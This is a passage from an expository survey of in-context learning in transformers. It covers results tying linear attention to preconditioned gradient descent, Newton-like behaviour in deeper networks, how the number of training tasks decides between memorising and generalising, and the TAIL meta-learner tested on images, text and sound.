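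Much of this follows from the architecture. A linear attention layer that receives the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the query x can only add up products of three factors, two from one of the examples and one from the query. Each product contains zero, one or two labels. Changing the sign of w changes the sign of the right answer and of the products with one label, but not of the other products. Since w and −w are equally likely in training, those other products can only add error, so the best layer leaves them out. The remaining sum is Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·Ax) for some matrix A, which is the prediction after one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero.

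The designers' choice of a single linear layer, together with the symmetry of the tasks, therefore fixes the form of the procedure. Meta-training only has to find A. Ahn and colleagues worked out the best A for normally distributed inputs. If n is the number of examples and the inputs have variance λᵢ along direction i, the best layer scales the step in that direction by

1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σ λₖ ]

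where the sum runs over all directions and the loss is an average over the examples. With unlimited examples this is 1/λᵢ, which cancels out the differences in variance. Two directions with variances of 4 and 1 get factors of 0.25 and 1. With ten examples the factors are about 0.20 and 0.63, so the layer takes shorter steps when it has less data, much as ridge regression would. The factors come from the distribution of inputs in training and stay the same for every support set.

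One such step solves the task poorly. On Garg and colleagues' problem, with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the formula gives a step size of 40/61, which leaves an expected error of 21/61, or about 0.34. Their transformer reached 0.0006. So the network whose inner procedure is known with the most certainty isn't very good at regression.

The theorems are weaker for deeper linear networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best two-layer network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. The proof assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions and restricts the weights to a symmetric form that implements gradient descent. For any number of layers, they showed only that certain preconditioned methods, including GD++, correspond to critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. A critical point need not be the best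 solution, and they showed that there can be several. In their experiments, three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs ended up near the predicted points, with a loss close to zero.

### How predictions change with depth and noise

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied transformers with ordinary softmax attention. They also set weights by hand to perform either a gradient step or an exact ridge regression update, but most of their evidence comes from comparing trained networks with known algorithms. Their main network had 16 layers and took inputs of eight numbers each.

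They compared the network's predictions with those of nearest neighbours, one gradient step, a single pass of gradient descent through the examples, ridge regression and least squares. Least squares was by far the closest, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many weight vectors fit the data and the network's predictions reveal its inductive bias. Its predictions were consistent with using the shortest of those vectors, as least squares does.

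When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the labels, ridge regression matched the network better than least squares did. If the true weights have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of (σ²/τ²)‖w‖² added to the summed squared error. Ridge regression with this penalty matched the network best at every noise level they tried, as Ortega and colleagues' argument about meta-training predicts. The argument also explains the result without noise, because the penalty is then zero and ridge regression reduces to least squares.

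The known algorithm that a network most closely matched also depended on its depth. Networks with a single layer came closest to one step of gradient descent, though it was still not a good match. Those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. All of them trained on the same noiseless problems, for which least squares is optimal, so limits on computation must have shaped the inner procedure in the shallower networks.

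Akyürek and colleagues then examined the networks with probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from another network's internal state. In a network for four-dimensional problems, a probe could recover Σ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Probes did much worse on a control network trained with one fixed w, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples.

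The order makes sense, since the weights are computed from Σ yᵢxᵢ. But the probes do little to distinguish between algorithms, because gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and least squares all use Σ yᵢxᵢ, and on noiseless data with enough examples gradient descent also ends at the least-squares weights. A probe can also recover quantities that the network never uses in its prediction. Linear probes did worse than nonlinear ones on the trained networks, which suggests that these networks store the quantities differently from the hand-built ones, where a linear probe could read them.

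### Gradient descent or Newton's method

If several algorithms reach the same answer, their intermediate steps may still distinguish them. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers of a trained transformer with the steps of gradient descent and of iterative Newton, a method that converges much faster.

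The least-squares weights are the inverse of S = XXᵀ times Σ yᵢxᵢ. Iterative Newton keeps an estimate M of that inverse and improves it by

M ← 2M − MSM

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5, Σ yᵢxᵢ is 10 and the correct inverse is 0.2. Starting from M = 0.1, the method gives 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199. For the query 3, where the correct answer is 6, these four values of M give predictions of 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. The first four steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1 give 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63.

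Newton's method here makes the same predictions that gradient descent makes after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Each gradient step halves the remaining error, while each Newton update squares the fraction of the original error that remains (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256). Someone who saw only the first two predictions, or only the final answer, couldn't tell the methods apart.

Fu and colleagues used the same problems and the same kind of 12-layer softmax transformer as Garg and colleagues. They froze the trained network and fitted a new output layer to the internal state after each layer, which gave them a prediction at every depth. For each layer, they found the number of Newton updates and the number of gradient steps that produced errors most similar to the layer's own. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton updates. The matching number of gradient steps grew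 exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these inputs, because a step short enough for the high-variance directions is far too short for the others. The transformer did about as well as 21 Newton updates, the same number as on ordinary inputs. A fixed preconditioner like the one in Ahn and colleagues' theorem can't explain this result, because the directions were drawn at random for every problem, so the network had to compute the correction from the support set.

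There is good evidence that this network isn't running plain gradient descent, at one step or a few steps per layer, but weaker evidence that it runs Newton's method in particular. Fu and colleagues found a similar layer-by-layer match with BFGS, another fast method, and claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They also built weights that run iterative Newton exactly, but this takes k + 8 layers for k updates. A 12-layer network built that way would manage four updates, while the trained one performed like 21, so the trained network must be doing something else.

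The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than the two papers' titles suggest. GD++ also uses the support set to correct for curvature. Each step turns a sum of squares λ into λ(1 − γλ)², so the highest power of λ triples with every layer. Newton's method roughly doubles it with every update, while plain gradient descent raises it by one per step. Fu and colleagues note later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton and converge as fast. Both groups therefore found that deeper networks correct for curvature, and much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology.

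None of these methods fully describes the network outside its training distribution. Newton's method, run to convergence, gives the least-squares answer however the inputs are scaled or distributed. Garg and colleagues' transformer was trained only on inputs that varied equally in all directions, and it stopped improving with more examples when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others.

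Architecture matters too. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network used for the bandits, on the same problems. Its error was much higher than the transformer's, and it fitted recent examples better than earlier ones, as gradient descent does when it takes a single step on each example in turn. They suspect the LSTM's limited memory is the reason.

### How training arrives at the procedure

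An optimal set of weights matters only if training can reach it. Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that gradient descent converges to the optimum for one layer of linear attention. For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. Garg and colleagues found that the loss stayed flat for a long time at the start of training, then fell sharply. The length of this flat period varied between runs and tended to grow with the dimension of the problem. On 50-dimensional problems, the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps unless training began with easier problems, in which all but five coordinates of each input were zero.

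An experiment by von Oswald and colleagues suggests what may happen during such a wait. Their hand-built layer needs each input and its label together in one item of the prompt, but the usual format puts them in two separate items. The researchers trained a two-layer attention network on the usual format. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend strongly on the next item, as it would if the layer were copying each label to its input's position. The loss then fell to that of one gradient step rather than two, so the first layer was apparently used only for copying.

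Training took about ten times as long as with the pairs already joined, and it worked only with softmax in the first layer, even though softmax hurts the regression itself. In other tests with softmax and further standard components, von Oswald and colleagues still found a resemblance to gradient descent after small changes to the architecture, though it was weaker than with linear attention. Ahn and colleagues extended their one-layer theorem to a different nonlinear attention, which replaces negative scores with zero. Their proof assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions and places a further restriction on the weights.

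The exact identity, the match between trained and hand-built weights, and nearly all the proofs about optimal weights apply to linear attention. For the softmax transformers most people use, the evidence that they run gradient descent comes from predictions and probes. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that language models learn from their prompts by a similar mechanism, but they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of that learning.

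### Choosing between algorithms, and tasks that are not linear

A network may also contain more than one algorithm. Meta-training can store the right ridge penalty in the weights if every training task has the same amount of noise, but if the noise varies, the network has to choose the penalty using the support set. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows, with explicit constructions and experiments, that transformers can select an algorithm based on the examples in this way. One mechanism in the paper is validation, which means running several candidate algorithms and keeping the one that best predicts held-back examples. The paper leaves open how trained transformers carry out the selection internally. If they do select, there may be no single algorithm that a network runs, since the algorithm could depend on the support set.

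For nonlinear functions, task identification is an alternative to gradient descent. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) constructed a softmax transformer that works this way. Its weights store reference functions chosen so that every function in the family is close to one of them. Attention compares the support set with each reference function, then averages the reference functions' values at the query, giving the best matches the most weight.

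Suppose the stored functions are the lines with slopes 1, 2 and 3. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the line with slope 2 fits perfectly and gets nearly all the weight, so the prediction for the query 3 is 6, which matches least squares. But if the true slope is 10, the stored lines can't produce a prediction above 9, while least squares gives 30. A test using only slopes between 1 and 3 might never reveal the difference.

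Shi and colleagues' construction shows what a transformer could do, and their experiment shows how much training on a narrower family of functions can improve its predictions. They used quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on all such functions and another only on a two-dimensional subset, without giving it a description of the subset. On functions from the subset, with four examples, the specialised transformer had a squared error of 0.078, compared with 0.667 for the transformer trained on the full family and 0.677 for ridge regression with all 21 coefficients.

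With 20 examples, the specialised transformer still had a lower error (0.016) than ridge regression (0.038). The error of the transformer trained on the full family had fallen only to 0.267, about seven times that of ridge regression. Garg and Akyürek found a close match with a textbook estimator on linear functions, but there was no such match here, even though ridge regression solves this problem in the same way once it is given the squares and products of the variables as inputs.

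## From remembering tasks to learning new ones as training tasks multiply

Garg and colleagues gave their transformer a new linear function in every training sequence, so it gained little by remembering old ones. If training instead draws repeatedly from a fixed list of tasks, a network can do well just by identifying which one it has been given, but this doesn't help it with a task that isn't on the list. Several groups have varied the length of the list while keeping the architecture and objective the same, to find out when training produces a network that can learn new tasks.

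### Scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues built their tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. For each task they drew a random matrix and multiplied every image by it, which turns each pixel into a mixture of all the original pixels. They also shuffled the ten labels, so every 3 might be labeled 7. A person couldn't read the resulting images, but images of the same digit still tend to resemble each other, so a learner can work out the labels from examples.

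They trained an ordinary transformer on sequences of up to 100 examples from a fixed list of such tasks, and named the result GPICL, for General-Purpose In-Context Learner. To test it, they compared the accuracy of the first and last predictions in a sequence. The behaviour changed as the list grew:

- **Memorisation.** With few tasks, the network classified images from listed tasks correctly from the start, and more examples didn't help. Each matrix probably leaves a recognisable pattern in the images, so a single image can reveal the task.
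- **Task identification.** With more tasks, accuracy rose over the sequence, but only on listed tasks.
- **Learning of unseen tasks.** With at least 8,192 tasks, accuracy also rose on new scramblings of the digits, and even on scrambled pictures of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

An ordinary classifier that is given one image at a time, with no labelled examples, can't make the last of these changes. Kirsch and colleagues found that the number of tasks such a classifier could fit grew only in proportion to its size. Large enough transformers had no such limit, because a network that learns from the labelled examples it is given doesn't need to store the tasks.

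The change from memorising to learning was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained networks with 32 random seeds for each number of training tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs produced networks that memorised the tasks and others produced networks that could learn new ones, with almost nothing in between. The networks that learned also had a lower training loss. A network of limited size stores thousands of scrambled datasets poorly, so the training objective here favours learning once there are enough tasks.

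### How well the trained network learns

Kirsch and colleagues compared GPICL with other learners after 99 examples. They meta-trained and tuned the systems on MNIST, so the systems had not seen the other datasets before. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing is about 10% accurate.

| System | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) | Random pairs |
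|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.31% | 50.78% | 37.89% | 14.84% | 10.16% | 100.00% |
| MAML | 53.71% | 48.44% | 36.33% | 17.38% | 11.33% | 99.80% |
| LSTM | 25.39% | 28.12% | 18.10% | 12.11% | 11.07% | 58.72% |
| VSML | 79.04% | 68.49% | 54.69% | 24.09% | 17.45% | 100.00% |
| GPICL | 73.70% | 62.24% | 53.39% | 19.40% | 14.58% | 100.00% |

VSML is an earlier system made of many small recurrent networks that share weights. In his doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) orders such methods by how much structure their designers build in. MAML has more than VSML, and GPICL has the least and depends most on its training data. On these tests, VSML's weight sharing still gave it a small advantage over GPICL.

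GPICL beat gradient descent, but the best gradient-descent baseline was a linear classifier that made only one Adam update per example. Going through the 99 examples many times might have improved it. The lead of about 3 points on MNIST could also be chance, because the figures come from only 16 sequences in each of 16 tasks per dataset, with three meta-training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the lead of about 11 points on Fashion-MNIST.

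The "random pairs" test uses ten random inputs with random labels, so there is no pattern to find, and a perfect score requires only storing the pairs and looking them up. The LSTM couldn't do this reliably, which Kirsch and colleagues attribute to the size of its state. They trained several architectures with states of different sizes and found that state size predicted success better than parameter count did. Architectures with equally large states learned new tasks about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different.

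The LSTM in the table had a hidden state of 256 numbers. A linear classifier for ten classes of 28-by-28-pixel images has 7,840 weights, in which gradient descent stores what it has learned. A transformer with Kirsch and colleagues' default settings stores about 2,000 numbers for every example in its input, or about 200,000 after 100 examples. The comparison is imperfect because larger LSTMs were also harder to train.

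A learned learner can also build on domain knowledge. When Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through an existing image classifier before scrambling them, a transformer meta-trained only on MNIST reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after roughly 100 examples.

### The long wait before learning starts

As in Garg and colleagues' experiments, the training loss could stay flat for a long time and then drop sharply. On 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, it stayed flat for about 35,000 steps. During that time, the loss on new tasks rose slightly because the network was memorising small regularities in the training data.

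Training on more tasks lengthened the wait before a network could learn new ones, while larger batches, which give less noisy gradients, shortened it. In one set of experiments, some networks still could not learn new tasks when training stopped at 50,000 steps. A network that fails to learn new tasks may therefore have had too little training, even if it was trained on enough tasks.

Kirsch and colleagues removed the wait by using the same arrangement of labels for part of every batch. This gave the network something easy to memorise, and it then went on to learn new tasks. Networks that had memorised too short a list of tasks didn't learn new ones, even with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and can produce late generalisation in other experiments. One of the lists in this test had 16,384 tasks, twice as many as were enough in the main experiment, so the threshold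 depends on the training set-up as well as on the tasks.

### Two predictors for linear regression

In linear regression, unlike with scrambled images, we can write down the best possible predictor, both for a fixed list of tasks and for the whole family that the list comes from. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this to work out which of the two predictors a trained transformer resembles.

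They drew M weight vectors w₁ to w_M from a normal distribution and trained only on those. Each sequence used one of these vectors, with new inputs x and labels w·x plus noise of variance σ². The Bayes-optimal predictor for this list estimates the weights as

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the summed squared error of wᵢ on the support set, and the pᵢ add up to 1. This is the memorising predictor. Like Shi and colleagues' construction, it averages stored tasks and gives the best fits the most weight.

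For the whole normal distribution, the Bayes-optimal predictor is again ridge regression:

ŵ = (XXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ

where X is the matrix of support inputs. This is the generalising predictor, and it contains no information about the training list. Both predictors multiply ŵ by the query.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training list contains only the slopes −1 and 2. Ridge regression then gives ŵ = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 0.25). For the query 3, the two predictors give these answers:

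| True slope | Support set | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (on the list) | (1, 2) | 6.00 | 4.80 | 6 |
| 2 (on the list) | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6.00 | 5.71 | 6 |
| 1 (not on the list) | (1, 1) | 5.98 | 2.40 | 3 |
| 1 (not on the list) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 6.00 | 2.86 | 3 |

In the last row, slope 2 has a summed squared error of 1 + 4 = 5 and slope −1 has 4 + 16 = 20. The ratio of their weights is e³⁰, so the memorising predictor gives slope 2 practically all the weight, even though that slope fits badly. The predictor does this because it only compares the slopes on its list with each other.

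On a listed task, the memorising predictor gets the right answer after one example, while ridge regression's prediction is still shrunk toward zero. On the new task, examples make the memorising predictor worse. Without examples, it averages the two slopes and predicts 1.5, which is closer to the truth than the 6 it predicts with them. If a learning algorithm's predictions must improve with more data, the memorising predictor is a learning algorithm for the tasks on its list but not for this new one.

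### Learning that the objective does not reward

Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that meta-training on a fixed list of tasks should lead towards the memorising predictor, however long the list is. A transformer that instead behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss than that predictor.

Raventós and colleagues nevertheless found such transformers. They used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew further, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and its training loss rose above the lowest possible value.

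They then trained the network on more sequences from the same lists. For lists with fewer tasks than a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, the extra training favoured memorisation. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression and improved its predictions on new tasks.

One possible explanation is that there are enough training tasks for any new task to closely match one on the list. But the memorising predictor did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks with this many training tasks. Another possible explanation is that the network stores the list imprecisely, which blurs each stored task into its neighbours. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that blurs tasks in this way and tuned the amount of blurring for new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

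The threshold also grew slowly as the problem got harder. It was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for inputs of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the dimension. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. For small networks, adding or widening layers raised the threshold, probably because a larger network can store more tasks.

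Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian because they depart from the best predictor for their training tasks. The same networks are close to Bayes-optimal for the distribution those tasks were drawn from, so the label depends on which distribution is meant. Either way, the objective alone doesn't explain why the networks approximate ridge regression when another predictor has a lower training loss. Something else in the network or its training must favour ridge regression.

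### Generalisation that appears and then fades

The order in which strategies appear provides more evidence. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so it was defined by a table of 100 probabilities. The training lists contained between 4 and 2,048 chains, and the network had to predict every next state.

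A generalising predictor can estimate the table by counting. If the network has seen state A n times before, and B followed it m times, the estimated probability that B comes next is

(m + 1) / (n + 10)

For a coin, the rule is (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n flips. With ten possible outcomes, it becomes (h + 1)/(n + 10), where h is the number of times a given outcome occurred in n cases. If B followed A in 6 of 10 cases, the estimate is 7/20, or 35%. A memorising predictor instead calculates how probable the observed sequence is under each stored chain, then averages the stored tables, giving more weight to chains that make the sequence more probable.

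Both approaches also have a cruder version that counts how often each state occurs and ignores the order, making four candidate strategies. Park and colleagues tested for sensitivity to order by shuffling the sequence. To test for memorisation, they gave the network sequences from new chains and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains.

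The network memorised short lists of chains and generalised from long ones. With lists of intermediate length, it changed strategy more than once during training. With 64 chains, it first counted single states, then pairs of states, and after about 1,000 training steps began to shift slowly towards retrieving stored chains. With 128 chains, its predictions on new chains improved suddenly at about 600 steps and later got worse, while its predictions on the training chains did not get worse. Park and colleagues connect this to Singh and colleagues (2023), who had observed in-context learning fade with further training and called it transient.

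This kind of fading is easy to miss because the training loss can fall smoothly while the network moves from a strategy that works on new chains to one that doesn't. Park and colleagues detected the change without testing on new chains by fitting a weighted mixture of the four strategies to the network's predictions on training chains. The mixture correctly predicted how well the network would do on new chains.

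Kirsch and colleagues got learning only with large networks, whereas Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised. One possible reason for the difference is that a chain takes only 100 numbers to store and counting pairs is simple, so extra capacity mainly helps memorisation. Scrambled images are harder to store and to learn from. When Park and colleagues reduced the number of states to two, so that each chain took even fewer numbers to store, the generalising strategy almost never became dominant, even with 2,048 chains.

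### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a trade-off between fit and complexity to explain why a network would adopt the generalising strategy early and abandon it later. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better, but it is more complex because it has to include the whole list of those tasks. The paper assumes that training favours simple predictors at first and gives more weight to fit as evidence accumulates.

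In their model, the network's prediction is a mixture of the two predictors, and the memorising predictor's share is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training. ΔL is the difference in average loss on the training tasks, which is positive when the memorising predictor fits better. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate both by writing each predictor as a program with its data and compressing the two together. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the network's behaviour.

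Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates, η is negative and the generalising predictor has the larger share. As N grows, η rises. At η = 0 the shares are equal, and at η = 3 the memorising predictor has 95%. A longer list delays the switch because it raises K_M and makes the two predictors more alike, which reduces ΔL. The time until the shares are equal depends on the ratio of the complexity term to γΔL, raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio would make the switch take four times as long.

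Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They fitted the model's constants on some combinations of list length and training time, then predicted the results for the rest. For regression, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformer's predictions on average, and it did about as well on the other two tasks. As predicted, the time until generalisation faded grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

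A fit this close with only three constants is good evidence that the trade-off describes behaviour, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. The complexity measure is the compressed size of a computer program, which may differ from how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues consider this a crucial limitation.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that more training on a long list only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor, because networks with long lists in their urn task kept drifting very slowly towards memorisation. Raventós and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training small networks four times as long, for two million steps, and saw no reversal above the threshold. But neither group can settle what would happen with unlimited training. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the shift to memorisation can take arbitrarily long if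 the list is so long that the memorising and generalising predictors hardly differ.

### Two circuits and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, identified which connections each strategy used in two-layer transformers trained on ten-state Markov chains. They replaced the signal through one connection at a time with an average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

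The network that generalised relied on an induction head, a mechanism researchers had already found in language models. The first attention layer gives each position information about the state before it. The second layer finds earlier places where the current state occurred and averages the states that came next. If the current state is A, this gives the proportion of times each state has followed A, which is almost exactly the counting rule.

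The network that memorised used a different circuit. It turned each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, averaged these lists over the whole sequence, and used the average, called a task vector, to select a stored chain. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the network uses the task vector to make its predictions.

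They found two thresholds in the number of chains. The lower one, at about 94 chains, results from a race between the circuits. With more chains, memorisation takes longer, but the induction head takes about the same time to form. Whichever circuit improves the predictions first reduces the training signal for the other. At exactly 94 chains, some of the 64 training runs formed an induction head early and others never did.

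Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each competing process. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Helping memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised the threshold tenfold. The first change affected only the training, not the network's architecture, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the threshold moved.

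Capacity does seem to set the upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises first and memorises later. The delay before it memorises grows rapidly as the list gets longer, roughly quadrupling each time the remaining distance to the upper threshold halves. Above that threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to generalise indefinitely, because it can't store and retrieve so many chains reliably. However, 7,000 is an extrapolation from shorter lists, and another method gave about 5,000. No finite experiment can distinguish a network that never switches to memorising from one that switches extremely slowly.

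Their analysis also suggests why a long flat period can precede a sudden improvement. In a simplified transformer, the induction head depends on two attention strengths, one for looking at the previous state and one for finding matches. At first, increasing either one barely lowers the loss. Once both are large enough, the loss drops steeply. Something similar might explain the long flat period in Kirsch and colleagues' experiment, which used a different network and different tasks.

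The two circuits don't correspond perfectly to the two strategies. In a reduced model, Gibson and colleagues found that the task-vector circuit can also generalise if the training list is long and the vector can hold about 100 numbers, which is enough for a whole table of probabilities. The circuit then approximates the same counting rule without an induction head.

### A learner or a lookup table

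In each of these experiments, the designers specified the same architecture and objective for networks that learn new tasks and networks that only look up old ones. Both kinds are algorithm-implicit, so the term doesn't distinguish them. Which kind training produces depends on choices that look like minor details, including the number of distinct tasks, the batch size, the network's width, the weight decay and when training stops.

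More data from the same tasks can make a network worse at learning new ones. Below Raventós and colleagues' threshold, extra sequences from the same tasks moved the network away from ridge regression. In the range where generalisation fades, an earlier copy of the network can handle new tasks better than the final one, but a designer choosing between them by training loss will pick the final one.

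No general number of tasks guarantees learning, and the published thresholds measure different things. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new tasks appeared by the end of training when the training list reached 8,192 tasks. Raventós and colleagues' threshold is the number of tasks at which further training changes from harmful to helpful, and Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold is the number needed for an induction head to form. The studies also differ in what they count as a new task. In the regression and Markov-chain experiments, new tasks come from the same distribution as the training list, while Kirsch and colleagues also tested on different collections of images.

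## A transformer trained on images that classifies text and sound

In the experiments so far, a trained transformer's new tasks had the same kind of input as its old ones, such as scrambled images. Woerner and colleagues meta-trained TAIL (Transformer-based Algorithm-Implicit Learner) only on image classification, then froze its weights and gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative and music clips to classify by genre.

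TAIL did about as well as simple explicit classifiers on reviews and music, and usually did better on images. Woerner and colleagues say their distinction between implicit and explicit learning explains why some methods generalise more broadly than others, but their own results fit that explanation poorly. ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, lists the paper as a poster. No other group seems to have published a reply or a replication yet.

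### How TAIL handles a task

Suppose the task is to tell five genres of music apart, given five clips of each. An encoder, a network that other researchers have already trained, first turns each clip into a list of numbers. TAIL uses wav2vec 2.0 for sound, DistilBERT for text, and ViT-H, a large network trained on about two billion captioned pictures, for images. The encoders stay frozen, so "trained only on images" describes only the transformer that comes after them.

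TAIL then copies the numbers into random positions in a longer list and fills the rest with zeros. It might turn (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) into (0.9, 0, 0, 0.2, −0.4). It uses the same placement for every clip in the task, so the distances between clips don't change. During meta-training, the placement changes from task to task, so the transformer can't learn, for example, that a high number in the seventh position means fur.

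Meta-training also produces a dictionary of 100 label vectors, each with 256 numbers. For each task, TAIL randomly assigns five of these vectors to the five genres and attaches to each support clip its genre's vector. Queries get a special marker instead.

A 16-layer transformer then processes the support set and all the queries in one pass. Every item can attend to every other, and the transformer receives no information about their order. A final layer scores the dictionary's 100 entries, and TAIL returns the genre whose entry scores highest among the five in use. Nobody specified how the transformer should compare a query with the support examples.

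Woerner and colleagues meta-trained the transformer, the dictionary and the final layer on tasks from ImageNet, Meta-Album and the medical collection MedIMeta. Each task had at most five classes, and the number of examples per class varied.

Processing the queries together takes much less computation, because the number of comparisons in an attention layer grows with the square of the number of items. With 100 support examples and 100 queries, processing each query separately takes 100 sequences of 101 items, or about a million comparisons per layer, while processing them together takes one sequence of 200 items, or 40,000 comparisons.

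### Results on images, reviews and music

Woerner and colleagues compared TAIL with two explicit classifiers. The linear probe trains a linear classifier on the encoded support set of each task. ProtoHead applies the rule from prototypical networks directly to the encoder's output, picking the class with the nearest average. Neither had any meta-training.

The other baselines were implicit. GPICL is the transformer that Kirsch and colleagues trained on scrambled digits. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) introduced SNAIL, which alternates attention with convolutions that combine each item with earlier ones at fixed distances. CAML comes from *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (Fifty, Duan and colleagues, 2023). Like TAIL, it puts a transformer that ignores order on top of a frozen encoder, but its label vectors are fixed, with equal lengths and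 equal angles between them. All the methods used the same encoders, and the four implicit ones had the same meta-training data.

The table gives selected accuracies in per cent, each averaged over 1,000 test tasks. Guessing gets 50% on the reviews and 20% on everything else.

| Task | Examples per class | Linear probe | ProtoHead | SNAIL | GPICL | CAML | TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-FS) | 1 | 75.95 | 73.24 | 76.37 | 77.54 | 77.93 | 84.35 |
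| Aircraft | 1 | 80.32 | 78.89 | 80.82 | 74.30 | 84.33 | 89.42 |
| Blood cells | 1 | 45.91 | 45.29 | 60.26 | 30.63 | 61.73 | 70.25 |
| Retinal scans | 5 | 49.61 | 49.37 | 35.36 | 41.64 | 46.48 | 50.64 |
| Chest X-rays | 5 | 25.10 | 25.04 | 21.52 | 22.70 | 23.30 | 23.68 |
| Paintings | 5 | 66.21 | 66.06 | 57.49 | 54.29 | 58.72 | 63.03 |
| Film reviews | 1 | 85.32 | 83.86 | – | 50.31 | – | 84.87 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 89.33 | 88.92 | – | 50.88 | – | 89.62 |
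| Music genres | 1 | 29.58 | 39.09 | – | 19.98 | – | 40.63 |
| Music genres | 5 | 38.02 | 54.74 | – | 20.03 | – | 55.33 |

SNAIL and CAML have no scores on reviews and music because they can't accept features of a different size from those in training.

TAIL came first on all four collections of everyday objects and on seven of the nine specialised image collections, with either one or five examples per class. The linear probe did best on the other two, chest X-rays and paintings.

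TAIL clearly beats both explicit classifiers on only one of the four review and music tests, music with one example per class. On music with five examples per class, it leads ProtoHead by 0.59 points, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.6. Its lead on reviews with five examples per class and its deficit on reviews with one are also within the margins of error.

It is still notable that a procedure learned from images works on encoded text and sound at all. GPICL scores above 90% on some image tasks but drops to chance on the music tasks with five examples, which have the same number of classes and examples.

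### What the encoders contribute

With one example per class, the linear probe classifies 85% of film reviews correctly. The text encoder must therefore already separate positive from negative reviews well, so a learner can add little. When Woerner and colleagues added text tasks to the meta-training, TAIL's one-example score on the reviews rose by only about a point. They take this as evidence that TAIL generalises to unseen kinds of data, but it may also mean that the encoder limits the score.

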